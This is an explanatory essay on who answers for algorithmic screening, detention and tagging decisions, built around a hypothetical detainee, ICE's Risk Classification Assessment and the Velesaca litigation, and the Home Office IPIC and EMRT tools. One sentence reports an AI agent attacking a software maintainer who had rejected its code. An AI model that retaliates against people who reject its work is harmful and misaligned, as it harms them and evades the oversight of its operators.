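# Human accountability for AI systems used to screen, detain and sanction people

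## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

Governments use software to help decide who may enter a country, who waits in detention for a hearing, who wears an electronic tag and who is penalised for welfare fraud. Some of these programs add up points using a simple formula, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. Private companies build and run many of these programs. The policy institute Chatham House describes companies in asylum and border control that play a large part in designing and carrying out state policy, and sometimes control it, without being as accountable as the state for people's rights.

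Human accountability for such a system means that some person has to answer for what it does. Immigration authorities often respond to this demand by saying that a human makes the final decision. Even if this is true, it settles very little about who is accountable, because that person may have had only a small part in shaping the decision.

### The people behind one detention

Suppose immigration police stop a man called Tomas, who has lived in the country for six years without a permit. The agency must either hold him until his hearing in two months or let him wait at home. It uses a recommendation tool, which is software that proposes an action for an official to accept or reject. The tool adds up points for the risk that a person will abscond and recommends detention at 60 points or more. Tomas scores 64, so it recommends detaining him.

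Twenty of those points come from the court service, whose records show that Tomas missed a hearing last year but not that the court had posted the summons to an address he had already left. The clerk who owns these data keeps them to schedule hearings and has never heard of the tool. The contractor that supplies the software decided that a missed hearing should count for 20 points, though its engineers had no way to tell an undelivered summons from an ignored one. The agency's purchasing office chose the contractor and signed a contract that keeps the formula confidential. In the spring, the policy office lowered the line from 70 to 60 after the minister asked for fewer releases. The system owner, the senior official in charge of the tool's purpose, settings and continued use, approved the change and renewed the licence.

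Then the file reaches the case officer, the official who accepts or rejects the tool's output in an individual case. She has fifteen minutes to decide. Her screen shows the number 64 and the word "detain", but not the points that produced them, and she accepts the recommendation. Agency rules require officers to write reasons only when they reject a recommendation, so her supervisor countersigns with no reasons to read. Nineteen days later, after Tomas has lost his job, a judge reviews the detention, hears about the old address from Tomas's lawyer, and orders his release.

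Several of these people could have changed the result, yet each can, with some justification, blame somebody else. Tomas would have scored 44 without the missed hearing. Under the old threshold, he would have fallen six points short of detention. A case officer who had the address history might well have sent him home.

The problem of many hands, in the classic statement by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejected the two usual approaches, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, and preferred to test each person separately. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explained that the tests are whether the person's act or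 omission helped to cause the outcome and whether the person acted without the excuses of ignorance or compulsion.

The tests distinguish between the people around Tomas better than one might expect. The head of the policy office moved the line knowingly and could have left it where it was. The court clerk helped to cause the detention but had no reason to foresee it. The engineers may say they did not know about Tomas's summons, but Thompson holds that negligent ignorance is no excuse. It is enough that they should have known such mistakes were probable, since summonses often go astray. The case officer might say that any colleague would have signed the same form. Thompson rejects this excuse because every colleague could use it, and then nobody would be responsible.

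An organisation that buys its software can more easily plead ignorance. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of the supply chain each participant can see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when separate components are combined, as happened in Tomas's detention. The court's record was good enough for scheduling, and 20 points may have been a fair average for people who miss hearings, but using the two together caused the harm.

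### What it takes to be accountable

In politics, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In 2007 the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens gave it a narrower definition, which most later writing on algorithms has borrowed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The head of the policy office is accountable in this sense if they have to tell a parliamentary committee why the threshold moved from 70 to 60, and could lose the post over the answer. Merely publishing the threshold on the agency's website is transparency, which helps a forum but does not replace one.

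In Bovens's account, the possibility of consequences matters, whether or not anyone imposes them. The consequences may also come from a different body than the one that asked the questions. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister.

When many people contributed to a decision, a forum has to choose whom to hold to account. Bovens lists four strategies. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, so that it doesn't have to identify individuals. It can call the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally, which is the official route in most public bodies. It can pick any member to answer for all, which offends most people's sense of fairness. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last strategy the most morally adequate, but it takes the most work, and in Tomas's case it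 would require access to a formula that the contract keeps secret.

### Three meanings of "a named human"

A demand for "a named accountable human" may therefore refer to quite different people. In Tomas's case there are three obvious candidates.

The case officer can release Tomas if she has the time, information and authority to reject the tool's result. She cannot change the threshold or correct the court's records, so later files will contain the same flaw. The system owner never sees Tomas's file, but he can suspend the tool, restore the old threshold or require the company to treat undelivered summonses differently. He can therefore address an error that recurs across thousands of files, which the case officer cannot do. Another official signs the risk acceptance, a decision that the system's remaining risks are tolerable and that the agency may use it. Before use begins, this official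 can refuse or attach conditions, such as a test of the tool against the court's address records. After signing, the official may lose that influence unless the approval expires or they can withdraw it.

One person may hold two of these posts, or an agency can create a separate one. A named accountable official is someone the agency designates, before use begins, who must answer for a system or a class of its decisions. Thompson similarly proposes that organisations appoint overseers in advance to answer for how the organisation works, so that someone is responsible if a known defect is later left unfixed. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but he admits that the two conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from closeness to colleagues.

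An official can be accountable for AI systems without being able to control them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a department that has an accountable official and runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, across its services. The official cannot tell which agents are acting, under whose authority or on what data. People disagree about whether a single person should bear the responsibility at all, since naming someone can focus an inquiry but can also create a scapegoat.

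### Explanation, liability, discipline and remedy

Suppose Tomas complains. He might want someone to explain the decision, a court to hold someone legally liable and make them pay, or the agency to discipline whoever was at fault. He certainly wants a remedy: his freedom, a corrected record and his lost wages. People often confuse these, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that they frequently confuse responsibility with liability.

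Any of the four can happen without the others. The judge gave Tomas part of his remedy when she ordered his release, although nobody had explained the 20 points. If the treasury settles his claim for damages, the state pays and every official may keep their post. If the agency reprimands the case officer, it has disciplined someone, but the line stays at 60. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish the accountable party, who answers for a harm, from the liable party, who compensates the victim. They favour strict liability, under which a victim can recover money without proving fault, for a range of harms to which many people contributed. This would compensate Tomas without telling him who was to blame.

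An honest explanation can also be worthless. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a public servant who ranks job applicants with rating software. When asked for her reasons, she truthfully replies that, given her time and training, the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method. She does not know that the software is unsuitable for that post. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable listener should accept her answer, and that blaming or punishing her would not produce accountability either. The applicant may have no right to an answer from the public servant's superiors or from the vendor. Tomas's case officer is in much the same position as the public servant.

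### Why an answer may never come

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and she named four barriers to it. One is the problem of "many hands", in which responsibility is spread across many people. Software makes this worse because programs combine modules from different teams and companies. Another is the "bug". Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming, as when the contractor in Tomas's case tells the agency that every database produces some false alarms. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when the agency's press office says that "the system" rated Tomas a high risk. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which is a cause but has no intent. The last barrier is ownership without liability, which the contractor has if it claims the formula as its property but disclaims responsibility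 for any harm from its use.

Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum herself, find that machine learning has strengthened the excuses. If a model is right 94% of the time, its developers can describe each wrong result as part of the expected 6%, even though people chose to accept that error rate. Cooper and colleagues also observe a reversed scapegoating, in which the maker blames the user. Tomas's contractor could do this with one sentence in the manual telling officers to check every score.

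The responsibility gap is a more radical idea. It refers to a harm for which no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the operator normally answers for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. Both rules assume that somebody could know and control what the machine would do, but a machine that keeps learning after delivery undermines that assumption. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings in use.

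This applies only to a limited extent in Tomas's detention case, because the tool has a fixed formula that somebody wrote and anybody with access could have tested. Matthias also dismissed the obvious solution of having a human expert check each result, arguing that some machines are meant for places with no expert, such as those that diagnose cancer in remote areas. A detention office does have an official on hand, so the dispute there is about whether that official can really check the tool's results.

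Autonomous agents revive the worry that nobody can answer for a machine's decisions. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of some arrangements, however hard everyone tries. They applied a list of 20 warning signs to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17. In one incident, an agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. But they acknowledge that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again. A government agency is in a good position to make such changes because it chooses its own suppliers and staff.

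### Deciding, recommending and selecting

Accountability also depends on where the software sits in the process. Under full automation, Tomas's score would trigger the detention order without any official opening his file. No case officer could be named, but the system owner and the official who accepted the risk still could be. With a recommendation tool, an official sees the score and decides whether to issue the order. A selection tool only picks the people officials will look at. It might put Tomas on a list for a home visit and leave everything afterwards to an officer's judgement. But he would not have met that officer without the score, and he may never learn that he was scored.

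Governments tend to stress the line between full automation and everything else. Chatham House reports, for example, that UK officials have given evidence that they do not use data-based risk profiling to make solely automated immigration decisions. Loi and Spielkamp think this is a poor place to draw the line, because a human always controls the automation, and a risk score that only assists a criminal court may deserve more concern than a fully automated translation of company news.

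A recommendation tool can also come close to full automation in practice. One sign is the departure rate, the share of cases in which officials decide against the recommendation. If it is near zero, the recommendations may be excellent, or officials may be showing automation bias, a tendency to follow the machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The rate alone is not enough to tell which. The important factor is meaningful human review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. Chatham House doubts that many asylum systems can provide this, because they have limited resources and training and are exposed to political pressure.

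Selection tools are easier to overlook because they produce no final decision to appeal against, but they can still do harm. Chatham House recounts a Dutch case about software that helped choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The court received too little information to verify how the software worked, and it found a violation of the right to privacy even though human investigators took over after the selection.

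### Four questions for each case

The chain of people behind a real system is rarely documented, and the official account usually starts with whoever signed the form. It helps to ask the same four questions about every case: who was responsible on paper, who controlled the outcome, what the contractor did, and who bore the consequences.

On paper, the case officer was responsible for what happened to Tomas because she signed the order. The policy office had more control over the outcome than she did, since it had moved the threshold he crossed. The contractor chose the 20 points and hid them from her. Tomas spent nineteen days in custody and lost his job.

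## The ICE detention tool in New York

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it normally has 48 hours to decide whether that person will wait for a hearing in jail or at home. Since 2013, its officers have used a recommendation tool called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to make this decision. The tool's use in New York City and the surrounding counties is unusually well documented because the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE's case data under freedom of information law and then sued. ICE requires both an officer and a supervisor to respond to each recommendation. Even so, Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that in 2018 the New York office detained without bond about 98% of the people it had the power to release.

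### How the tool reaches a recommendation

Congress requires ICE to detain people with certain convictions and most people with a final removal order. This group made up about 35% of the New York cases. For most of the others, section 1226(a) of the immigration statute lets an officer detain the person, set a bond of at least $1,500 or release them without one. To be released, the person has to satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and that they will attend their hearings.

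The tool combines an interview with records from immigration databases and the FBI's crime database. Koulish and Evans describe four sections. One lists "special vulnerabilities" such as pregnancy, serious mental illness or sole responsibility for a dependant. Another checks whether detention is mandatory. A third scores danger to the public from the number, severity and recency of the person's offences. The last scores the risk of flight, which originally depended mostly on length of residence and community ties, including family, a stable address and a lawyer. The software converts both scores to low, medium or high, and each combination leads to a set recommendation.

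The tool initially had four possible recommendations: release, detention with a suggested bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. It recommended release for people with two low ratings. The officer then recorded whether they agreed and had to give reasons only if they disagreed, the same rule that Tomas's case officer worked under. A supervisor made the final decision. Amy Belsher, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told The Intercept that ICE gave people a basic form announcing their detention, without their risk levels or the tool's recommendation.

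The tool's builder is harder to identify. The main court ruling does not name a builder or contractor, and Koulish and Evans refer to "the RCA's designers" without identifying them. The documents are clearer about who controlled the settings. In February 2015, ICE's field office directors received an email about changes to the scoring method, sent on behalf of Marc Rapp, the assistant director for Law Enforcement Systems and Analysis. The email does not prove who decided on the changes, but it places control of the formula at headquarters, well above the officers who used it.

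### How release disappeared from the tool

ICE could make the tool stricter by changing the points for each fact about a person, the severity assigned to each offence, the cut-offs between risk levels, or the recommendation for each combination of levels. Koulish and Evans document all of these.

The February 2015 version, under President Obama, stopped recommending bond for anyone. It also redefined "flight risk" by making the date of entry the main factor, and someone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 could no longer get a low rating, whatever their family ties. Drug possession, previously a low-severity offence, now produced a medium danger rating. Koulish and Evans argue that the tool had by then stopped measuring risk and instead reflected the administration's enforcement priorities, which favoured deporting recent arrivals.

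The June 2017 version of the tool, introduced under President Trump, could no longer recommend release. It could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The plaintiffs alleged this change in their lawsuit, and a 2022 settlement supports their account. In it, ICE agreed to tell its New York officers that the tool, "as currently programmed", could recommend only detention or a supervisor's choice between detention and release. ICE had still not restored the release recommendation by then, under President Biden.

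### From 47% to 4%

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed the class action *Velesaca v. Decker* in February 2020. Their complaint, which The Intercept published as *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020), alleges that ICE's New York office had adopted an unannounced "No-Release Policy" alongside the altered tool. Its most striking evidence concerned people whom the tool rated as a low risk of both danger and flight.

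Those figures come from David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, who analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs. Judge Alvin Hellerstein reproduces the counts in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020). Between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, the office released 348 of 874 low-risk people and set a bond for another 61, a total of 409, or 47%. From 6 June 2017 to September 2019, it released 9 of 322 and set a bond for another 3, a total of 12, or just under 4%. The later figure is 3% in the complaint, perhaps because the complaint leaves out bonds, and 4% in The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The 47% and 4% figures both count a bond as a release, even though some people cannot pay.

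The Intercept presented the corresponding detention rates, 53% and 97%, as the tool's recommendations. In Hausman's analysis, they are final decisions, which officials made. The difference matters for determining who was responsible.

The 47% figure also averages years with very different rates. According to Koulish and Evans, the office detained 35% of low-risk people without bond in 2014, about two-thirds after the February 2015 change, and between 80% and 100% from 2017 onwards. Among everyone eligible for release, detention without bond had already risen from 60% in 2014 to 94% in 2016. The 2017 change therefore completed a shift toward detention without bond that had begun two years earlier. Its clearest effect was on the low-risk group, the only people the tool had still recommended for release.

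In a preliminary ruling, Judge Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. He relied mainly on the figures for all arrests, in which releases and bonds fell from roughly 30% of cases to around 2%, and wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". The case settled before any trial.

The claim about departures from the tool's recommendations is weaker. The complaint alleges that after the 2017 change, the New York office departed from less than 1% of the tool's recommendations to detain. Hellerstein did not adopt this figure. It also excludes every case the tool referred to a supervisor, although news coverage has sometimes repeated it as a departure rate for the tool as a whole.

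### ICE's defence

ICE denied that it had any such policy. William Joyce, the deputy director of the New York field office, said in a sworn declaration that officers considered each person individually and released those who satisfied them that they were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. He attributed the high detention rate to the backgrounds of the people arrested and to a nationwide rise in people failing to appear for hearings after release. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved people with a conviction or a pending criminal charge, and some of the rest had old removal orders. Government lawyers added that a supervisor always made the final decision, that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors, and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often than before.

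Some of this is persuasive. Jose Velesaca, the lead plaintiff, had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge also refused him bond at his hearing 34 days after his arrest. The regulations put the burden of proof on the person in custody, so a high detention rate is not unlawful in itself.

Hellerstein rejected the explanation because it did not fit the timing. If criminal records explained the collapse in releases, the share of arrested people with records should have jumped around 2017. ICE did not claim that it had, and the evidence before him indicated that the office was arresting more people with no criminal background. The supervisors' growing role could not explain why they had almost stopped releasing anyone. The government never argued that a blanket policy would have been lawful, so its case depended on showing that ICE was making individual decisions.

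### When officers disagree with the tool

Research on departures from the RCA suggests that officers do not always follow the tool unthinkingly. Koulish and Calvo, in a study that Koulish and Evans summarise, found that officers overrode low-risk recommendations more often than high-risk ones, so they disagreed with the tool mainly when it was lenient.

In February 2017, shortly after the new administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, ICE supervisors in New York overrode the tool in about 15% of cases involving people with a low danger rating. By May the share was almost 40%. In June, ICE removed the tool's release recommendation, and the override rate dropped sharply.

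Koulish and Evans think the overrides helped to cause the change. ICE has said that it judges the tool by how often its officers override it, which gives the designers a reason to make the tool agree with the officers. Koulish and Evans report that an earlier revision, in December 2013, also responded to disagreements between the tool and supervisors. The timing in 2017 fits their account, but it also fits a simpler one in which the new enforcement policy influenced both the officers and the people who rewrote the formula.

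Officers may rarely depart from the tool's recommendations because the agency adjusted the tool until it recommended what they already wanted to do, rather than because the tool is excellent or because of automation bias. Laboratory experiments on automation bias usually hold the machine's advice fixed, so they cannot detect this. An auditor would need the history of changes to the formula as well as the record of decisions.

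Removing the release recommendation also changed what counted as a disagreement. In May 2017, an officer who wanted to jail someone with two low ratings had to reject the tool's advice and explain why. After June, the same case could go to a supervisor without a recommendation. If the supervisor then ordered detention, the case would not raise the departure rate.

### What a 1% departure rate can correct

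Even if the figure of under 1% is only an allegation, it is worth working out what it would mean. Suppose a tool handles N cases and gives the wrong recommendation in a share e of them, which makes eN errors. Officers depart from the recommendation in a share d, or dN cases. A departure can correct one error at most, so officers correct no more than dN errors. As a share of all errors, that is

dN / eN = d/e.

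If 10% of the tool's recommendations are wrong and officers depart from 1% of all recommendations, they can correct at most one-tenth of the errors. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 100 wrong recommendations and officers depart from 10, so at least 90 errors stand, however skilled the officers are.

This is the best case, because it assumes that officers depart from the tool only when it is wrong. If they picked their 10 departures at random, they would on average correct one error and overturn nine correct recommendations, leaving 108 wrong decisions instead of 100. The limit applies only if the tool is wrong more often than officers depart from it. At an error rate of 1%, ten well-chosen departures in 1,000 cases could correct every error.

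Nobody has measured the RCA's error rate in New York, and it would be hard to do, since a person in jail cannot show that they would have come to court. The best clue is the complaint's statement that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE had detained, once they got a hearing. That figure is not an error rate, because the judges decided weeks later, often after hearing from a lawyer and seeing new documents, and because it does not separate people whom the tool had recommended detaining from those it had referred to a supervisor. But if even a quarter of that 40% reflected bad recommendations, e would be 10%, and review at the alleged departure rate would leave at least nine in ten errors uncorrected.

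An agency can also use the formula to check any claim that human review makes a tool safe. It can have independent reviewers decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation, use their answers to estimate e, and compare that estimate with d. If d is much smaller than e, human review is missing most of the errors. But the test would miss the problem in New York after 2017 unless it also covered cases in which the tool made no recommendation.

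### The injunction, the settlement and the order to comply

Hellerstein granted the injunction on 31 March 2020 and published his reasons in May. He barred the field office director, Thomas Decker, and any successor from applying release practices stricter than those in use before 6 June 2017. The order did not require ICE to restore the old version of the tool. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government unsuccessfully asked the judge to narrow the order, then filed an appeal and withdrew it in October. In December the plaintiffs moved to enforce the injunction.

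The parties settled on 10 March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the New York office to decide each case individually. An officer had to complete, sign and date a worksheet for each person and write down the main considerations, including when the decision was to detain. ICE had to train its officers and supervisors, though it alone chose the content of the training. It also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers every worksheet each month and a quarterly spreadsheet with 21 items per person, including both risk scores, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed, and the final decision.

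The settlement created what Mark Bovens calls a forum. The plaintiffs' lawyers received the information they needed to question the office, and a judge could impose consequences, including longer monitoring. But the agreement left two large gaps. The court could not use it to overturn an officer's decision in an individual case, although the worksheets could serve as evidence that the office was breaking the agreement. ICE could also still change the tool as it liked, as long as it told the lawyers when it removed one of the 21 items. Officers received a written reminder that they could always consider release, whatever the tool recommended.

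The reminder had little visible effect. In March 2025, shortly after the three years of monitoring were due to end, the plaintiffs asked Hellerstein to enforce the settlement. They alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites the legal news service Law360. Biden was president for most of that period.

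Hellerstein ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 August 2025, according to City Limits. This time he found that ICE was violating the agreement. Newsday reported that he cited figures showing that only 0.8% of cases between March 2022 and February 2025 had ended in release and 0.4% in a bond, and concluded that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". He ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by a day for each day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Anne Venhuizen, told City Limits that it was unclear what compliance would look like.

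By then ICE had found another way to avoid individual decisions. The settlement covers only people whom ICE holds under section 1226(a), so it does not help anyone whose detention ICE classifies as mandatory. In July 2025, ICE began to classify detention as mandatory for people who had entered the country without inspection. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, endorsed this reading of the law that September, although many federal district judges rejected it. Under that reading, a low risk score does not help someone who crossed the border unlawfully, as Velesaca had. His fellow plaintiff Abraham Uzategui had entered lawfully as a visitor and overstayed. In a case like his, ICE would still have to make an individual decision, and it could still use the RCA to do so.

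### Who could have changed the outcome

The officer and the supervisor, whose responses appear in each record, were formally responsible and had the authority to release people. The settlement was in effect a three-year trial of making them more accountable through signatures, written reasons, training and outside scrutiny, while ICE kept control of the tool. Releases and bonds stayed at about 1% of cases, which suggests that better paperwork for case officers was not enough to restore individual judgement.

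The people who changed the tool had more influence than those who decided individual cases, because one revision altered the starting point for every later case. But they did not determine the result alone. The revised tool left low-risk cases for supervisors to decide, and supervisors nearly always chose detention. Many had been overriding recommendations of release before the 2017 revision. The department's leadership set the enforcement policy, and both the officers and the tool shifted toward it. The revision removed a recommendation that someone would otherwise have had to reject, with reasons, each time ICE jailed a person it had rated low-risk.

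Nobody had to answer for that revision as an officer now has to answer for a worksheet. The lawsuit named individuals, including Decker and the acting heads of ICE and the Department of Homeland Security, but only in their official capacities. When the acting heads left, the court automatically substituted their successors. Substitution keeps a legal duty in force when officials leave, but it does not require the person who approved a change to explain it. According to the complaint, the New York office never explained or even acknowledged its shift to near-total detention.

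The only contractors in the case are county jails, which rent beds to ICE. The jails had no say over which detainees they received. The plaintiffs sued the sheriff of Orange County because his jail held Velesaca, but the settlement's terms do not apply to him or the county.

The complaint states that detainees waited between several weeks and nearly three months for a first appearance before a judge, and that people arrested by the New York office had lived in the United States for sixteen years on average. The settlement required ICE to pay $75,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs but provided no compensation for anyone who had been detained.

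## The Home Office tools that recommend removal and tagging

The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, uses two tools to make recommendations about people it may remove from the country. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) picks out cases and recommends the next step in each, which can be towards removal. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The ministry tells critics that an official considers every recommendation and makes the final decision. ICE's lawyers said much the same about the agency's supervisors in New York, but the Home Office has explained its position in more detail, and a regulator has accepted part of it.

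Most of what the public knows about IPIC comes from redacted manuals and impact assessments. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before the Home Office released any of them to it. The group later combined them with documents from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and two firms of solicitors.

### From a business rule to the accept button

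IPIC runs on what the Home Office calls business rules. It described them to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which also settles disputes over freedom of information requests. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends a next action to consider. The Home Office keeps the actual conditions secret. A hypothetical rule might include everyone whose last appeal has failed, exclude anyone with a new claim pending, and recommend that a caseworker consider arranging the return of the rest.

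The rule first runs across the widest possible pool of records. Managers then narrow the results to suit operational demands, and the tool lists what remains in order of priority. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports that managers have ten kinds of filter, including location, and that officials can also filter by nationality. Two people in the same legal position may therefore be treated differently if a manager decides to work through one nationality that month.

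According to Privacy International, IPIC uses a person's name, date of birth, immigration history, detention details, health, vulnerabilities and criminal convictions. It also uses "associations data", which link the person to others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reported in October 2024 that the manuals show IPIC can also process information from GPS tags.

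The official then accepts the recommendation as appropriate or rejects it. Officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. A rejected recommendation also stays open to change for longer than an accepted one. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that officials with a backlog will take the easier option.

The nudge to accept recommendations could be strong. Suppose an official handles forty recommendations a day, four of them wrong, and needs ten minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting the four wrong ones would take her forty minutes of writing. If she accepted all forty, she would have no explanations to write and her supervisor would have none to read.

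There is a reasonable case for asking officials to explain rejections, since the explanations can show the people who write the rules where a rule goes wrong. But explanations of acceptances would show whether anyone had looked at the file, which is why the New York settlement required written reasons for detention as well as release. The time limits are harder to defend. Officials have less time to reverse an acceptance on the screen than a rejection, even though a mistaken acceptance can push someone towards removal, while a mistaken rejection delays the Home Office.

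### The case for leaving it to the official

In its defence, the Home Office says IPIC saves staff from searching for the next record to work on, so they can spend the time on casework. The software has fixed rules and does not learn from past cases, so it cannot change its own behaviour after delivery. Officials have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and the ministry says it encourages them to reject any they think are inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also checks a random sample from its data and business rules once a year.

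On this view, IPIC does roughly the job of a good filing clerk in an immigration office. The ministry says officials consider the same factors whether a case reaches them through the tool or by hand. Without the tool, somebody would still have to choose which file to open first, perhaps less consistently and with no written rule for an auditor to examine. The caseworker has the legal authority to stop and can see the individual file, so it is sensible to make them responsible for the individual decision.

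In November 2024 the ICO accepted much of this, agreeing that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, had not been trained on data and did no profiling. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the manuals, and it held that publishing them would be likely to help people evade immigration control. It did not rule on whether the reviews complied with data protection law.

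There was also a dispute over what the tool recommends. The Home Office told the ICO that it did not use IPIC's rules for visa applications, removal directions (formal orders for someone's removal) or decisions on bail and its conditions. Privacy International found training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit. These accounts are partly compatible, because recommending that an official take up a case for return is different from issuing the order. But the Home Office also told the ICO that many kinds of casework fell outside the requester's list, and that it had been right to answer only the literal question. The ICO considered this a full answer, though people learned from it only what the tool does not do.

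The Home Office's defence is weak mainly because it concerns what happens after a case reaches the top of the list. A caseworker can refuse to act on the file in front of her, but she has no say over the rule that put it there or the filter a manager applied, and she cannot see the similar cases the filter left out. If a rule selects too many people of one nationality, the pattern will be unfair even if every caseworker handles her files properly. The Home Office has had this problem before. In 2020, under threat of litigation, it agreed to withdraw a visa-sorting algorithm that discriminated between nationalities.

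That leaves most of the control over such a pattern with the system owner and the managers who set the filters. The Home Office says it develops IPIC's rules itself, so there is no outside supplier to blame, and in principle it should be easy to find the person who wrote or approved a rule. The official account nevertheless stresses the role of the caseworker, who has less influence over the rules than anyone else involved.

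### A score that decides how long the tag stays on

The EMRT leaves the official with less to decide. Home Office guidance requires a review of each person's electronic monitoring every quarter, and when the person makes representations or appears to have broken their bail conditions. The tool helps with the quarterly reviews by recommending that the person either stay on the ankle tag or move to a "non-fitted device", which they carry and which prompts them for biometric checks several times a day.

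A "harm score", which the tool can generate automatically, comes before that recommendation. The score sets the minimum period someone must spend on the ankle tag before they can move to the other device. Privacy International says the score in fact determines the total time on both devices.

Suppose a score sets a minimum of twelve months. The reviews at three, six and nine months all fall within that minimum, so the tool would presumably recommend the tag each time. A different official might sign each review, correctly noting that the minimum period had not expired. If none of them can reopen the score, the decision to tag the person for at least twelve months was made before the first review, and it is unclear which official made it. Privacy International reports that reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation, and it argues that the score itself amounts to a fully automated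 decision.

Data from the tag can also count against its wearer. Privacy International uncovered an unpublished policy that appears to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions, and the EMRT then uses these breaches to assess compliance. People who wear the tags say they constantly fear a flat battery or a misreading of their movements. A reviewer who sees recorded breaches would need to know whether the person hid from the authorities or the tag lost its signal.

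Private companies run the tagging service. One of them, Capita, earned £38 million a year from it, according to Privacy International. Capita did not decide who should wear a tag, but equipment that a contractor maintains produces the contact record, and a Home Office official may have no independent means of checking that record.

The Home Office used the EMRT in more than 1,700 quarterly reviews over an 80-day period in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. That is about 21 reviews per calendar day, so the tool was in routine use. It is hard to judge from this figure how much care officials took without knowing how many shared the work and how often they rejected a recommendation. At the end of that year, the report *Constantly on edge* raised concerns that the Home Office was not carrying out the reviews properly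 and called for a human decision-maker to take a meaningful part in them.

Two courts and the ICO have since ruled against the tagging policy itself, all within three months, according to Privacy International. The ICO (2024) found that a pilot scheme for tagging migrants had breached data protection law. The Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive continuous tracking was, including for people who were vulnerable because of their asylum status or poor English. The ICO issued an enforcement notice and a formal warning, but the notice covered the tags and the data from them, not whether the EMRT's reviews were lawful.

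The tagging of people arriving by small boat ended, but the Home Office kept access to the data it had collected. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* concludes that little else appears to have changed and that newer policy documents still conflict with the corrections the ICO wanted.

### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

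On 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to stop the use of both tools. In its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues that the Home Office lacked a clear legal basis, told people too little, reused data collected for other purposes and kept some of it for too long. It also argues that human review was so weak that some decisions were in effect fully automated.

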